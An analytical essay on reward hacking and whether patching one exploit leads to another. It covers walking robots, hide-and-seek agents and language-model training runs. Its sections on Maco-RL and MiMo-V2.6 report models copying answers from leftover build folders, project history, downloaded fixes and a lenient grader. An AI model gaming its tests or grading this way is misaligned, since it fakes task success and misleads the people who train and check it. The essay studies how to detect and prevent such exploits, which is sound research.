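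A search for history commands would be a reasonable test of whether the old exploit had gone, but it could miss a re-exploit, because a model that found the answer somewhere else would not need those commands. An attacking agent found previously unseen exploit paths in MiMo-V2.6's training tasks, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe several such alternatives in *Maco-RL*. They trained language models on a mixture of programming, terminal and office tasks. On a SWE-bench task, a model retrieved the repair from the project's history. In CodeWorld, where the tasks involve adding features to software, a model copied the finished code from a leftover build folder. On a related test, a model recovered the code from a parallel source folder. In one early training run, such copying occurred in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and 42.84% of those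 that earned any reward.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the revealing history, the build files, the installed copies and the parallel folders, and protected the test files against tampering. The paper does not give the order in which the team found or closed the leaks, so we can't tell whether the models turned to build folders after losing access to the history, which would be a good example of the nearest-unblocked-strategy hypothesis. The three cases each come from a different set of tasks, so they could just as well be separate leaks that the team found independently. The paper also gives no copying rate after the clean-up to compare with the 12.33%.

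### Three repairs to one training run

The same paper documents another problem much better. A language model does part of the grading in the office tasks, and it was too lenient about malformed tool calls. At step 93 of training, one attempt received full marks even though the system had rejected 90 of its calls. By step 95, every office attempt used for training contained rejected calls, and the reward was collapsing.

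An appendix to the paper shows that the team made three successive repairs and that training broke down again after each of the first two. The main text lists the remedies together and reports that training then stayed stable from step 170 to step 270, so someone who read only the main text could easily conclude that one round of repairs had solved the problem.

| Resumed from | Change | What happened next | Same starting point without the change |
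|---|---|---|---|
| Step 70 | A deduction of 0.1 for each format error | Renewed degradation at step 146 | Collapse ending at step 97 |
| Step 130 | Half the response length, and at most 50 turns instead of 150 | Collapse at step 187 | Degradation at step 146 |
| Step 170 | Zero reward and an immediate end after the first malformed call | Stable to step 270 | Collapse at step 187 |

The last column is unusual because each time, the team went back to a saved model from before the breakdown and continued with a new rule, so the failed run serves as a comparison for the patched one. The comparisons suggest that each repair helped, at least for a while. However, each version was run only once, and 100 stable steps are limited evidence for the final repair when the first repair also held for 76 steps.

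These patches failed one after another, but probably not because the model found new exploits. As far as the account shows, the same trouble with tool calls came back. The average reward also fell, whereas an exploit should raise it. The lenient grader allowed a bad habit to spread until the model could no longer use its tools. Anyone counting patch failures needs to separate this kind of relapse from a new exploit, but most published accounts lack the detail to do so.

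### What a repository can add

Public code could fill some of these gaps. A code repository keeps a history of commits, which are saved sets of changes, each with a date and a short message. If a team commits every change to its reward, the history shows which penalty came first. Someone could also train a robot with the code from just before a patch and again with the code from just after it, to make the comparison that the original team never ran.

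*legged_gym*, from ETH Zurich's Robotic Systems Lab, is one of the most widely copied repositories for walking robots. It accompanies a paper from September 2021, but the team created the public repository on 18 October 2021, according to the Ecosyste.ms index entry *Isaac Gym Environments for Legged Robots*. Much of the tuning behind the paper therefore probably happened elsewhere. The creation date does not prove this, because a team can upload an older commit history to a new repository.

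The later record is also split, because the maintainers moved all the environments to another framework, Orbit, which became Isaac Lab, and announced that the old repository would receive only limited updates. A researcher would have to match code across both projects to follow one penalty from its first appearance to its present weight. Rerunning the early versions is also awkward, since they require old releases of Python and other software, and Nvidia has since replaced the simulator the team wrote them for.

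Isaac Lab also spreads a reward over several files. *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* contains functions shared by many rewards, while each robot has its own list of terms and weights. A change to a shared function can alter the rewards of many robots without changing their lists. A search for reward patches limited to weight changes would miss such a change.

A reward term with a weight of zero may be left over from an abandoned patch, or it may have been inherited from another project. The reward in MotrixLab's *Unitree GO1 Locomotion*, for a four-legged robot, includes a penalty for tilting the body, with a weight of minus zero. Someone may have tried the penalty and turned it off because it caused trouble. But six other weights in the list are identical to those in an example configuration for legged_gym in Context7's *legged gym*, an automatically generated guide. MotrixLab's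 designers probably inherited much of their list, and the unused penalty may have come with it.

Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces Isaac Lab's reward code for H1, a two-legged robot, and raises a similar question. H1's code inherits a general list of reward terms but deliberately replaces the penalty for vertical movement with "None". The code doesn't show whether the penalty had produced a strange gait in H1 or whether the designer expected in advance that a two-legged robot would need to bob up and down.

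The same code gives a weight of −200 to ending an episode by failure, compared with 1.0 for matching the commanded speed. In LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py*, documentation for a framework built on legged_gym, the corresponding penalty is zero by default, but a switch allows only positive total rewards. The large penalty and the switch could both be solutions to the same problem. If the total reward at each step is negative, a robot can raise its return by falling over and ending the episode quickly. A large penalty for failure removes that advantage, as does keeping the total from dropping below zero. This explanation is plausible, but the code would look the same if the designers had foreseen the problem and never watched a robot exploit it.

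Comments and documentation help more when they explain what a term is for. osrbot's *Design Notes* gives the purpose of each term in an Isaac Lab project, including penalties for limping, spinning, moving backwards and standing still when told to move. These penalties may respond to failures that happened or to ones that the designer anticipated. Menlo's *reinforcement learning reward design* gives a reason unrelated to exploits. The humanoid robot Asimov has a narrow stance, so its designers gave it stronger penalties for instability.

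Public discussions come closest to recording an exploit as it happens. In *Legged robots stand still despite the rewards*, a user gave Solo12, a small robot, the rewards of a different robot, ANYmal. After falling several times, Solo12 tended to stand still, even though moving at the commanded speed earned reward. In *How to tune feet_air_time weight for reward*, a user's robot walked without lifting its feet. The user had tried rewarding the time its feet spent in the air and reported that weights from published papers did not carry over to this codebase. Another user later reported the same problem and asked whether anyone had solved it.

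Neither report establishes that the robot exploited its reward. Standing still may have had the highest return, or the robot may have stopped exploring before it discovered walking. The same ambiguity appears in *Train Custom Robot Dog with RL Locomotio*, a post on Nvidia's forum. During training, the robot's reward rose from a very low value to around zero while its episodes shrank to almost nothing. It flailed its legs, touched the ground and reset. The robot may have learned to escape negative rewards by failing early, or it may have been getting worse at standing and collected fewer penalties because its episodes were shorter. Computing the return of a robot that stayed upright longer would help distinguish between these explanations.

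People mostly post questions about reward debugging when they are stuck, so forums contain many unsolved problems and few patches that worked on the first try. Commit histories often leave out failed attempts. Programmers often squash a series of commits into one before publishing a change, which removes the intermediate versions, and a designer who tries twenty weights in an afternoon may commit only the last. Readers may then be unable to tell whether a penalty worked immediately or came after ten that failed.

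### What 43 repositories yielded

In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for real faults in reinforcement learning programs, so that they could catalogue them and build a testing tool from the catalogue. They began with more than 27,000 GitHub files, from 4,272 repositories, that mentioned one popular training library. They removed projects with few users, contributors or commits, and then tutorials and code examples, which left 43 repositories.

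From these they took problem reports with labels such as "bug" or "error", commits with "fix" in the message, and proposed code changes. A keyword search narrowed these to 1,120 items. They added 1,667 posts from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. Two people examined each item. Their agreement was modest at first (0.546 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and rose to 0.926 after they met to resolve their differences.

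The resulting catalogue has 48 types of fault, several of which concern rewards. Some rewards combined their terms badly, with walking robots as the main example. Others were too sparse, did not cover everything the agent might do, or had problems of scale, such as missing or unnecessary normalisation. In one fault, the designer had not set φ, the number assigned to each state, to zero where episodes end. This breaks a condition in the proof by Ng, Harada and Russell, so the added bonus can change which policy is best.

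This is good evidence that reward faults occur in ordinary projects as well as in memorable stories. It shows almost nothing about sequences of faults, because Thomas and colleagues classified each fault separately. A reward that went wrong, was patched with a penalty and went wrong again could appear as two unconnected entries, one entry or none.

Their filters also suit ordinary bugs better than exploits. A commit with the message "add foot slip penalty" does not contain the word "fix". On Stack Exchange, Thomas and colleagues dropped posts without an accepted answer and posts with "how" in the title. Either rule would have excluded a question like the one about feet that would not leave the ground. These choices made sense for their purpose, but a study of re-exploits would need to track every change to each reward over time, whatever the programmer called it.

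### An illustrative model of selection

Even if every published story were complete, the stories would still be a selected group. A model with invented numbers shows how selection can affect the re-exploit rate. Suppose every project begins with one exploit. Each patch is followed by a new exploit with probability q, regardless of what happened before, and otherwise the exploits stop. If three patches fail, the team abandons the project and publishes nothing.

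Of 1,000 hypothetical projects with q = 0.5, 500 finish after the first patch, 250 after the second and 125 after the third, and the remaining 125 teams give up. The 875 published projects used 500 + 2 × 250 + 3 × 125 = 1,375 patches, or 1.57 each. If every team had persisted until a patch held, the average would have been 1/(1 − q) = 2. Of the 1,375 published patches, 500 failed, so the naive estimate of the re-exploit rate is 0.36, below the true rate of 0.5.

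With q = 0.8, the distortion is much larger. Only 488 of the 1,000 projects are published, with an average of 1.85 patches, whereas persistent teams would have needed an average of 5. The naive rate is 0.46. Under this rule, the published rate cannot exceed 0.5 even if almost every patch fails, because the worst projects go unpublished.

Now suppose someone collects stories about reward hacking from the published projects and keeps only those with a re-exploit. For any q above zero, the first patch failed in every story they keep. Counting every patch in those stories, including the final ones that worked, helps surprisingly little.

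| Chance that a patch fails (q) | Projects abandoned | Average patches if every team persisted | Average patches in published projects | Re-exploit rate in published projects | Collected stories with a re-exploit | Re-exploit rate over all patches in collected stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 2 | 1.57 | 0.36 | 100% | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 51.2% | 5 | 1.85 | 0.46 | 100% | 0.59 |

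Abandonment makes patches look more successful than they are, while the collector's taste makes them look less successful. The two biases do not reliably cancel. Counting every patch in the collected stories gives a figure that is too high when q is 0.1 or 0.5 and too low when q is 0.8. Someone who knew that both biases were present, but not how strong they were, could not tell whether to adjust the figure up or down.

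Selection bias weakens claims about how often re-exploits happen much more than claims that they can happen, because leaving projects out of the record does not add a re-exploit to a project that never had one. Ofria's digital organisms are therefore good evidence that another exploit can follow a patch, even if many uneventful successes went unreported, but they are no evidence of how often one does.

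In this model, plain counts would also be enough to recover q. Among published projects, the number that needed two patches divided by the number that needed one is exactly q, even though some projects were abandoned. With q = 0.8, 200 projects finish after one patch and 160 after two, and 160/200 is 0.8. The collector has discarded the projects that needed only one patch, but can get the same answer by dividing the number that needed three by the number that needed two.

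Real projects would vary more than this. Suppose that half of all teams have an easy task, with q = 0.2, and the other half a hard one, with q = 0.9. The ratio of two-patch to one-patch projects would then be 0.28, even though about two thirds of all patches fail. Patches may also become more reliable as a designer learns about the task, or less reliable as the reward grows more complicated. Researchers could test these possibilities with patch counts, but not with the final reward alone.

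### How strong are the real biases?

Nobody has good figures for how often teams abandon a project because of repeated exploits. William Punch's collaboration with the physicists ended this way, but an ordinary search of published results might never have found that case.

Real collectors are less extreme than the one in the model. Dharna and colleagues asked for surprising stories, which favours strange exploits, but few of their anecdotes include a re-exploit, and their version of Ofria's story leaves one out. Their collection probably exaggerates how entertaining exploits are more than how often patches fail. The model's collector is closer to a writer who searches such collections for examples of the nearest-unblocked-strategy hypothesis.

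There is little direct evidence on selective reporting in reward design. The closest thing to an audit is Knox and colleagues' check of ten driving papers, which covers one field up to 2021. The main text of *Maco-RL* (2026) omits failed repairs that its appendix reports, which shows that such repairs can drop out of a summary even when researchers are willing to publish them. Neither case suggests dishonesty. A paper about a new training method has limited space, and its readers mostly want to know which version worked.

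Chance also biases what gets reported. Reinforcement learning can give different results when only the random numbers used in training change, which is why Thomas and colleagues trained ten agents for each combination of task and algorithm. Many designers of large robots or language models cannot afford that many training runs. If a patched reward still leads to an exploit in three training runs out of ten, a designer who trains once has a 70% chance of seeing no exploit and reporting that the patch worked.

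## How can an exploit caused by a patch be told from one that was hidden?

If a patch caused the exploit that followed it, a better patch may remove the exploit. But if the patch only uncovered the exploit, rewriting the patch will not help, because the flaw is elsewhere in the reward.

Whether the patch caused the exploit or the exploit was already there but hidden also affects what the case is evidence for. Yudkowsky's argument concerns exploits that already scored well before the patch, so an exploit that scores well only because of a clumsy penalty is mostly evidence about the penalty.

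An exploit that people first see after a patch can have any of four histories:

- A masked exploit already paid more than the intended behaviour before the patch, but a more profitable exploit outcompeted it.
- A patch-created exploit beats the intended behaviour only because of the patch.
- A newly reachable exploit also paid before the patch, but the learner finds it only by way of the patched policy. For example, a robot that has learned to hop may stumble on a somersault that a robot sliding on its knees would never have tried.
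- A merely unnoticed exploit was already part of the agent's behaviour, perhaps in one episode out of fifty, and people saw it only when they began to watch more closely.

Old recordings can identify an unnoticed exploit, provided that the designer kept them. Distinguishing the others takes some arithmetic and usually some extra training.

### Re-scoring the new behaviour

The first test is to re-score recordings of the new exploit and of the intended behaviour under the old reward. If the exploit already scored higher than the intended behaviour, the patch did not create it, but if the exploit scores higher only under the new reward, the patch did.

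Suppose that a robot is meant to walk, and that its possible behaviours have the invented returns in this table.

| Behaviour | Old return | Return with a penalty of 6 for knee contact | Return with a joint-speed penalty instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee-sliding | 12 | 6 | −1 |
| Hopping | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Walking | 8 | 8 | −1 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot trained well under the old reward slides on its knees. The designer penalises knee contact, and the robot starts to hop. Hopping already scored 10 under the old reward, compared with 8 for walking, so it was a masked exploit.

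Suppose the designer had penalised fast joint movement instead, subtracting 13 for knee-sliding, 11 for hopping, 9 for walking and 0 for standing still. Every way of moving would then return −1, so the robot would do best by standing still. The penalty would have created this exploit, because under the old reward walking returned 8 and standing still returned 0.

The same arithmetic works for any penalty. Let W and E be the returns of walking and of the exploit before the penalty, and let p<sub>W</sub> and p<sub>E</sub> be the amounts the penalty subtracts from them. The penalty creates the exploit if W was larger than E but W − p<sub>W</sub> is smaller than E − p<sub>E</sub>. This requires p<sub>W</sub> − p<sub>E</sub> to be larger than W − E, so the penalty must reduce walking's return more than the exploit's. The joint-speed penalty reduces the return of walking by 9 more than that of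 standing still, which exceeds the original difference of 8. The knee penalty subtracts nothing from walking's return, so it cannot create an exploit.

Readers can sometimes use this as a rough check on a published reward, without any recordings. In the reward that Dowdy and Chagas Vaz describe for a four-legged robot, a clean walk never triggers the penalty for thigh contact, but it probably incurs at least a small penalty for jerky actions. The penalty for jerky actions is therefore more likely to create an exploit.

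The check assumes a competent walk, but a robot that is still learning stumbles, often onto its knees. If a clumsy walk earned 3 under the old reward, the knee penalty would reduce that to −3, which is less than the robot would earn by standing still. The robot might then learn to stand still, even though a competent walk would earn 8. This would not strictly be an exploit, because walking well still earns more, but the penalty would have caused the problem. Designers should re-score the intended behaviour at the skill level the agent had reached, as well as at its best.

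### Where re-scoring fails

Adding a penalty doesn't change the robot's environment, so recordings from before and after the patch remain comparable. Adding a wall does change the environment, and the recorded movements may be impossible without the wall, in which case the exploit's return in the old environment is undefined. The designer can run the new policy in the old environment, but if it does badly there, the reason may be that it was trained with the wall.

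Often the designer never saved the earlier policies. The designer can partly make up for this by training an agent directly for the exploit, for instance by rewarding only hopping, and then scoring that agent under the old reward. This shows whether some version of hopping scored well before the patch, though not necessarily the version the original robot would have found.

Re-scoring also can't show whether training would have discovered a behaviour that earns reward. For example, in a task from *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), a language model had to write to a protected file, which worked only if it first read an access file and requested permission. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The model never read the access file, even when its prompt stated the rule, and every method that relied on reward alone ended with no successes. After a single demonstration,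 the model succeeded every time on tasks it had not seen.

Reading the access file was the intended behaviour here, but an exploit could be just as hard to discover. Re-scoring would correctly show that the exploit would have been rewarded before the patch too, and a designer might wrongly conclude that it would have appeared without the patch.

### Closing the first flaw by another means

In a second test, the designer replaces the patch with a different change that also stops the old exploit, trains again, and checks whether the same new exploit appears. For the sliding robot, the designer might replace a knee penalty with a rougher surface on the simulated knees, so that they no longer slide. If the robot hops with either change, the hopping does not depend on the penalty. If the robot stands still under the joint-speed penalty but hops when its knees are rough, that penalty probably caused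 it to stand still.

Combining this alternative-repair test with re-scoring gives four possible results.

| Did the exploit beat the intended behaviour under the old reward? | Does it also appear with a different repair? | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Masked |
| Yes | No | Newly reachable through the original patch |
| No | No | Patch-created |
| No | Yes | Both repairs created it |

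The last row can occur if the two repairs have the same side effect. A penalty on energy use would be a poor alternative to a penalty on joint speed, because both penalize movement and the robot might stand still under either. A better alternative would penalize the intended behaviour as little as possible.

A "no" in the middle column requires several training runs, because a single run can miss an exploit by chance. The designer can check for a newly reachable exploit more directly by starting from the policy learned under the original patch and continuing training with the other repair. If the exploit now appears, the earlier policy probably made it reachable. A full study would test every repair from every starting point.

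### Two analogies, and their limits

Programmers deal with a similar problem. If a program crashes while opening a file, it never reaches a faulty calculation further down. Fixing the crash exposes the wrong result, and the programmer may blame the fix. This is called fault masking. In other cases, the fix does introduce a new error. Programmers usually tell the two cases apart by running the same input on the program before and after the change.

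*MiMo-V2.6* describes two ways such comparisons go wrong. In some security tests, an AI agent must write an input that triggers a known bug, and the grader accepts the input if it crashes the old version of the software but not the repaired one. If the repair was incomplete, the grader rejects correct inputs because the repaired version still crashes. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also change the verdict. Xiaomi's developers instead required the crash to match the known bug in type and location.

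If a reward designer changes a penalty, the terrain and the learning rate together, comparing the versions before and after can't isolate the penalty's effect. It helps to identify an exploit by what the robot physically does, because different exploits can have similar returns.

The analogy is imperfect. A masked software fault has no effect because the program never runs the faulty code, but a robot can hop at any time and earn reward for it under the old reward function. Masked exploits may therefore appear briefly in early training, before the agent finds a behavior that earns more, so old training videos are a sensible place to look for them.

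Statisticians face a harder version of the problem when several causes of death compete. If an animal dies of heart disease, nobody can observe when pneumonia would have killed it. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that records of the time and cause of each death aren't enough to determine how long animals would live if one cause disappeared. Any such records fit both a model in which the causes are independent and infinitely many models in which they are related.

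The paper works through an example with two related causes of death. With one set of numbers, 37% of animals would survive to age 10 if only the first cause existed. The usual calculation, which assumes the causes are independent, gives 14%, even though it reproduces the observed deaths perfectly.

In reward debugging, the equivalent of a death record is a note of which exploit appeared first in each training run. Suppose that exploit A came first in 60 of 100 runs, exploit B came first in 10, and neither appeared in the other 30. If A had been impossible and nothing else had changed, B would have appeared in between 10 and 70 runs, and we cannot narrow this range from the notes. Bedford and Meilijson's *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* discusses bounds of this kind for a machine that can fail in two ways. Even a large collection of reports of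 first exploits would therefore leave great uncertainty about how many others were available at the time.

Additional measurements sometimes help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which data on other explanatory variables overturn the negative result. Researchers also need to be clear about the question. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* recommends stating whether they want, for example, the effect if the competing event were eliminated. A robot designer should likewise state how they would eliminate the first exploit, since a knee penalty and rough knees might lead to different behaviour.

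Tsiatis's result applies to people who can only read records. A designer with working code is much better off than a biologist, because the designer can fix the first flaw, train the same agent again, and compute how much reward a hidden exploit would have given the agent.

### Patches that change the environment

The hide-and-seek story in the collection by Dharna and colleagues shows how much a changed environment complicates telling an exploit caused by a patch from one that was hidden. The story is about *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), in which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams, hiders and seekers, in a simulated playground with boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned anything during the hiders' head start.

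According to Dharna and colleagues, the playground originally had no boundary, and hiders grabbed a wall and ran away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The team then added walls around the playground and a penalty for going too far outside it. Later, hiders found that they could push a ramp through the wall by shoving it into a corner at the right angle, which kept the seekers from using it.

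The accounts differ on how common the running was. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win, while a summary on the technology site Packt Hub says that hiders learned to run endlessly with a box in rare cases when there was no penalty. Both may be right if hiders discovered the trick in few training runs but always won once they knew it.

The arithmetic for penalties shows that the penalty in this patch can't have created the ramp trick, because hiders who stay inside the playground never incur it. The patch also added walls. If the exploit is described narrowly, as pushing a ramp through a wall, then the walls made it possible.

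But the trick helped the hiders by depriving the seekers of ramps, and in an unbounded playground the hiders could have dragged the ramps away without it. They had little reason to do so while running away worked. Hiders who stayed out of sight for all 144 steps that counted in an episode earned 144, the highest possible return, so removing the ramps could not have earned them more.

The published training runs support this broader description. Seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the hiders' shelters, and hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there, which the rules allowed. The seekers' use of ramps therefore gave hiders the incentive to get rid of them. The flaw in the simulated physics gave hiders an illegitimate way to do something that was already rewarded.

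In a competitive game, then, re-scoring has to hold the opponents fixed. The seekers' later trick of riding on top of boxes also exploited the physics, but it became useful because the hiders had locked the ramps. It appeared after about 380 million episodes, and no patch had provoked it.

Training with the walls alone and with the penalty alone would still be useful. Baker and colleagues varied whether outer walls were present during training, so in some games the penalty was apparently the only thing that kept hiders nearby, although Dharna and colleagues presume it was a backup in case agents got past the walls.

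The same paper does contain a clean removal test, though of a different penalty in a different game. Seekers earned reward for collecting food, and hiders lost the same amount. Hiders also received a penalty if they came too close to the outer wall after their head start. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used their head start to push the motionless seekers into a corner and shut them in with boxes.

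Baker and colleagues then varied the penalty. Without it, the hiders still trapped the seekers and learned to do so in about half the training, but one hider now stayed inside the trap. When the penalty applied for the whole episode, learning took about twice as long as in the original game, and the hiders pushed the seekers with a box while staying near the centre themselves. The penalty therefore affected how quickly the hiders learned to trap the seekers and how they did it, but it did not cause the trapping. Without the comparison, someone might well have suspected the penalty was the cause, because a penalty for approaching the wall gives hiders an obvious reason to deal with the seekers early.

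In a contrasting case, researchers removed a restriction on a simulated humanoid. Walking tasks commonly end an episode when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Researchers who turned this rule off told Dharna and colleagues that the robot immediately fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, its torso and hands in the air and its feet rarely touching the ground.

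This is good evidence that the height rule had been blocking hip-sliding, although it existed for another reason. Inherited rules like this can act as patches without anyone realizing it, so a designer's first reward may already block some exploits. If the designer later relaxes the rule to let a robot crouch, hip-sliding could appear and seem to be caused by that change.

The account is weaker evidence that hip-sliding is an exploit. The algorithm was searching for many different gaits, sorted by how long each foot touched the ground, rather than only for the highest return. A slide that barely uses the feet fills an otherwise empty category, even if it is slow. The account gives no return for the slide or for ordinary walking, so we can't tell whether a standard learner would have preferred the slide.

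### Penalties that lead to inaction or copying

The example in which a joint-speed penalty makes standing still the best option has real counterparts. In their most extreme experiment, Li and Shi trained a language model to prove theorems with a penalty for each failed step and no reward for a finished proof. All three training runs collapsed to almost no successes. The collapse is unsurprising because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors and so gets the best possible return.

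Li and Shi had no earlier reward to patch in this experiment, so it is better understood as a limiting case than as a re-exploit. Real patches usually leave a reward for success in place. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, success earns 1, and each attempt incurs an average penalty of c. Trying then beats doing nothing only if p > c. A weak model may not meet this condition at the start of training, even if a strong one would meet it easily.

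Li and Shi's customer-service experiment is closer to a real patch. A model handled airline requests, and it learned the task when they rewarded only the outcome. When training included generic rules, such as one requiring confirmation before certain actions, the model soon stopped taking the risky actions at all. This is fairly strong evidence that the rules caused the inaction, because training without them did not lead to it.

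Li and Shi also tried rules drawn from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, and the model did not collapse into inaction. This resembles an alternative-repair test and suggests that the choice of rules mattered more than having rules at all. However, Li and Shi also phased out the procedural rules early in training, so the comparison is imperfect.

Penalties don't always have this effect. On a set of command-line tasks, Li and Shi kept the reward for success and penalised destructive commands. Violations fell from 3.71 per episode to 0.66, and the model took roughly three times as many productive actions as a model trained on outcomes alone. Success was rare in both groups, so the experiment is not a strong test of competence, but the model clearly had not become passive. The result fits the arithmetic above, since a sensible solution rarely needs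 a destructive command and so rarely incurs the penalty.

The case in Krishnan and Evans's *RLNVR* (2025) is messier. They trained a small language model to write social media posts about news articles. The reward was higher for posts that resembled successful ones on Bluesky, a social network, and it already included a penalty for copying the prompt. After about 100 steps, the model's eight replies in each batch were identical, consisting of an article's title and a link. The researchers penalised replies that were too alike, and the model started to repeat phrases within a reply, which they penalised as well. The model also began to output its own instructions instead of a post.

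Krishnan and Evans blame the accumulated penalties. They think any creative reply risked several penalties at once, so the model learned to copy familiar text because that was safest. If they are right, the patches created the copying exploit. Their explanation is plausible, but their figures are inconsistent.

They list five penalties in the initial system: 0.2 to 0.3 for copying, 0.1 for lack of diversity, 0.15 to 0.2 for repetition, 0.2 for suspicious patterns and 0.2 for an empty reply. They give the total as "up to" 0.85, but the penalties add up to between 0.85 and 1.0. They later write that they fixed the problem by cutting the maximum total from 2.8 to 0.85, so the same total appears as both the cause of the problem and its solution. Perhaps the list shows the penalties after the cut, since a drop from 2.8 to 0.85 is about 70%, within the 60–75% reduction they report.

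Even the lower total breaks Krishnan and Evans's own rule that stacked penalties should not exceed half of the typical positive reward. They put typical rewards at 0.1 to 0.8, so the limit would be 0.4 at most. One of the penalties was for copying, so copying could be safe only if the check missed some kinds of copied text, such as the model's own instructions, or if other replies received even larger penalties. They do not explain which was the case.

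The earlier collapse into identical replies may not have been an exploit. The two batches with published rewards, one from the productive phase and one from the phase in which replies were becoming alike, both average 0.36. Two batches are limited evidence, but they give no sign that the more uniform replies earned more.

The training method compares each reply's reward with the average for its batch, so the model learns nothing from identical replies. This explains why the model would stay stuck, but not why it got stuck. Krishnan and Evans interpret the identical replies as the model finding a safe option.

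This case would be relatively easy to re-score because the reward depends only on text. Someone with the saved replies could run them through the reward with and without each penalty, keeping each batch together because the diversity penalty compares replies with one another. It would be harder to establish what ended the copying, because the researchers both reduced the penalties and rewrote the instructions that the model had been repeating, and they report no run with only one of these changes.

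### Flaws that were open all along

Xiaomi's search for exploits in its programming tasks gives the clearest evidence that hidden flaws can exist alongside visible ones. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the developers closed the first exploit paths and reran their attacking agent, which repeatedly found more.

Many of the repairs deleted files, such as build logs and leftover copies of the solution. Deleting a file rarely opens a new route to the answer, so most of the exploits found later had probably existed from the beginning. Restrictions on access are less clear-cut, because they could make honest work harder and a remaining leak more attractive, although the leak would still have existed before the restriction.

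The report also describes models cheating on tasks that involved repairing public software. One model installed a newer release and read the corrected code. Others downloaded the corrected file, copied the whole current version of the project, or read the online discussion of the bug. If the developers had blocked only newer releases, a model might have switched to downloading the file. That would have looked like a typical re-exploit, but it would have been a masked exploit because the download would also have passed the tests under the old rules. Xiaomi restricted network access to block these routes together.

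These findings don't establish how often hidden flaws turn into exploits during ordinary training. The developers had the attacking agent look for weaknesses and gave it examples of earlier exploits. A model that is only trying to pass tests may never come across some of the paths the agent found. But a model that improves during training may also discover shortcuts the agent missed, so the developers continued to audit its attempts. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% throughout the final run, though this excludes any that the audits missed.

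## What do complete records of reward design show?

Published stories leave out most of the rewards that designers try. In a few studies, researchers watched people or programs design rewards and kept a fuller record, including the unremarkable versions. The researchers mostly wanted to learn about designers and design tools, so these records contain more about how rewards change than about how agents respond.

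### Thirty experts and a grid world

The most useful record of people designing rewards comes from Booth and colleagues, who also ran the survey that found trial and error to be the norm among practitioners. They gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour each to design a reward for Hungry-Thirsty, the small grid world in which an agent must find food and water. All 30 came from American research universities, and 17 were doctoral students. Each participant trained at least three agents, choosing the reward, the learning algorithm and its settings, and submitted a final combination. Participants thought aloud while an experimenter took notes, and the researchers kept the sequence of rewards each person tried.

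A reward in this study is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it counts as hungry unless it has just eaten. The real measure of success is the number of steps without hunger, so participants could have given 1 for each of those steps and 0 for the rest. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward, but 97% of participants wrote a more elaborate one. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

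Booth and colleagues then checked whether each submitted reward described the task. They computed a near-optimal policy for the reward and compared its number of hunger-free steps with that of a near-optimal policy for the real measure. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had submitted a reward whose best policy fell short on the real measure in at least one layout.

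Participant 23's reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. In the hard layout, an agent does best under this reward by staying at the water and remaining hungry, as a rough calculation shows. On the smaller of the study's two grids, walls put opposite corners up to nine steps apart. Staying at the water earns about 0.5 per step. Eating earns an extra 0.5 per step for about ten steps until thirst returns, or about 5 in total. The agent must then walk nine steps back while hungry and thirsty, earning 0.55 less per step than if it had stayed, which cancels the gain. It also has only about a 39% chance (0.9<sup>9</sup>) of reaching the food before it becomes thirsty again. In the easiest layout, the walk takes three steps, so the agent loses less than 2 on the return and the trip is worth making.

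The cause in many cases was a habit of judging each situation separately. Most participants (83%) ranked the four situations from best to worst and assigned numbers to match, while only 30% mentioned how reward adds up over an episode. Participant 25 used the ranking approach and produced a reward under which the agent should drink forever. Participant 23 warned that rewarding an agent for being hungry but not thirsty, while penalising it for being both, would lead it to collect reward at the water. The reward participant 23 submitted has this combination. The published account doesn't say whether the warning came before or after the participant settled on those numbers.

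Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that passed in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) overfitted their reward to their own algorithm or settings. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on all of these participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. For each of the 15, a discarded reward did better than the submitted one under at least one algorithm. The threshold for "better" was lenient, at 20,000 extra hunger-free steps over 5,000 training episodes, or an average of 4 of the 200 steps in each episode. Some differences were much larger. Under one algorithm, participant 20's discarded reward produced about 28 hunger-free steps per episode, while the submitted reward produced almost none.

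Changes in layout also make it hard to judge what an edit achieved. The program moved the food and water at random whenever a participant trained a new agent, so an edit to the reward often coincided with a new layout. If an agent behaved well before an edit and stayed at the water after it, the participant might blame the edit even if the old reward would also have failed in the new layout.

### What the public data could reveal

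Booth and colleagues tested the submitted rewards for validity but did not report how validity changed from one draft to the next. They released their code and data, so a reanalysis could examine this if the files keep the drafts in order. Thirty people wrote an average of 4.1 rewards each, which gives roughly 90 revisions. The smaller grid has only 64 combinations of position, hunger and thirst, so a computer can quickly find the best policy for every draft in every layout. The reanalysis could then check whether each revision removed an exploit, left it in place or introduced one, and could also score the new best policy under the previous draft.

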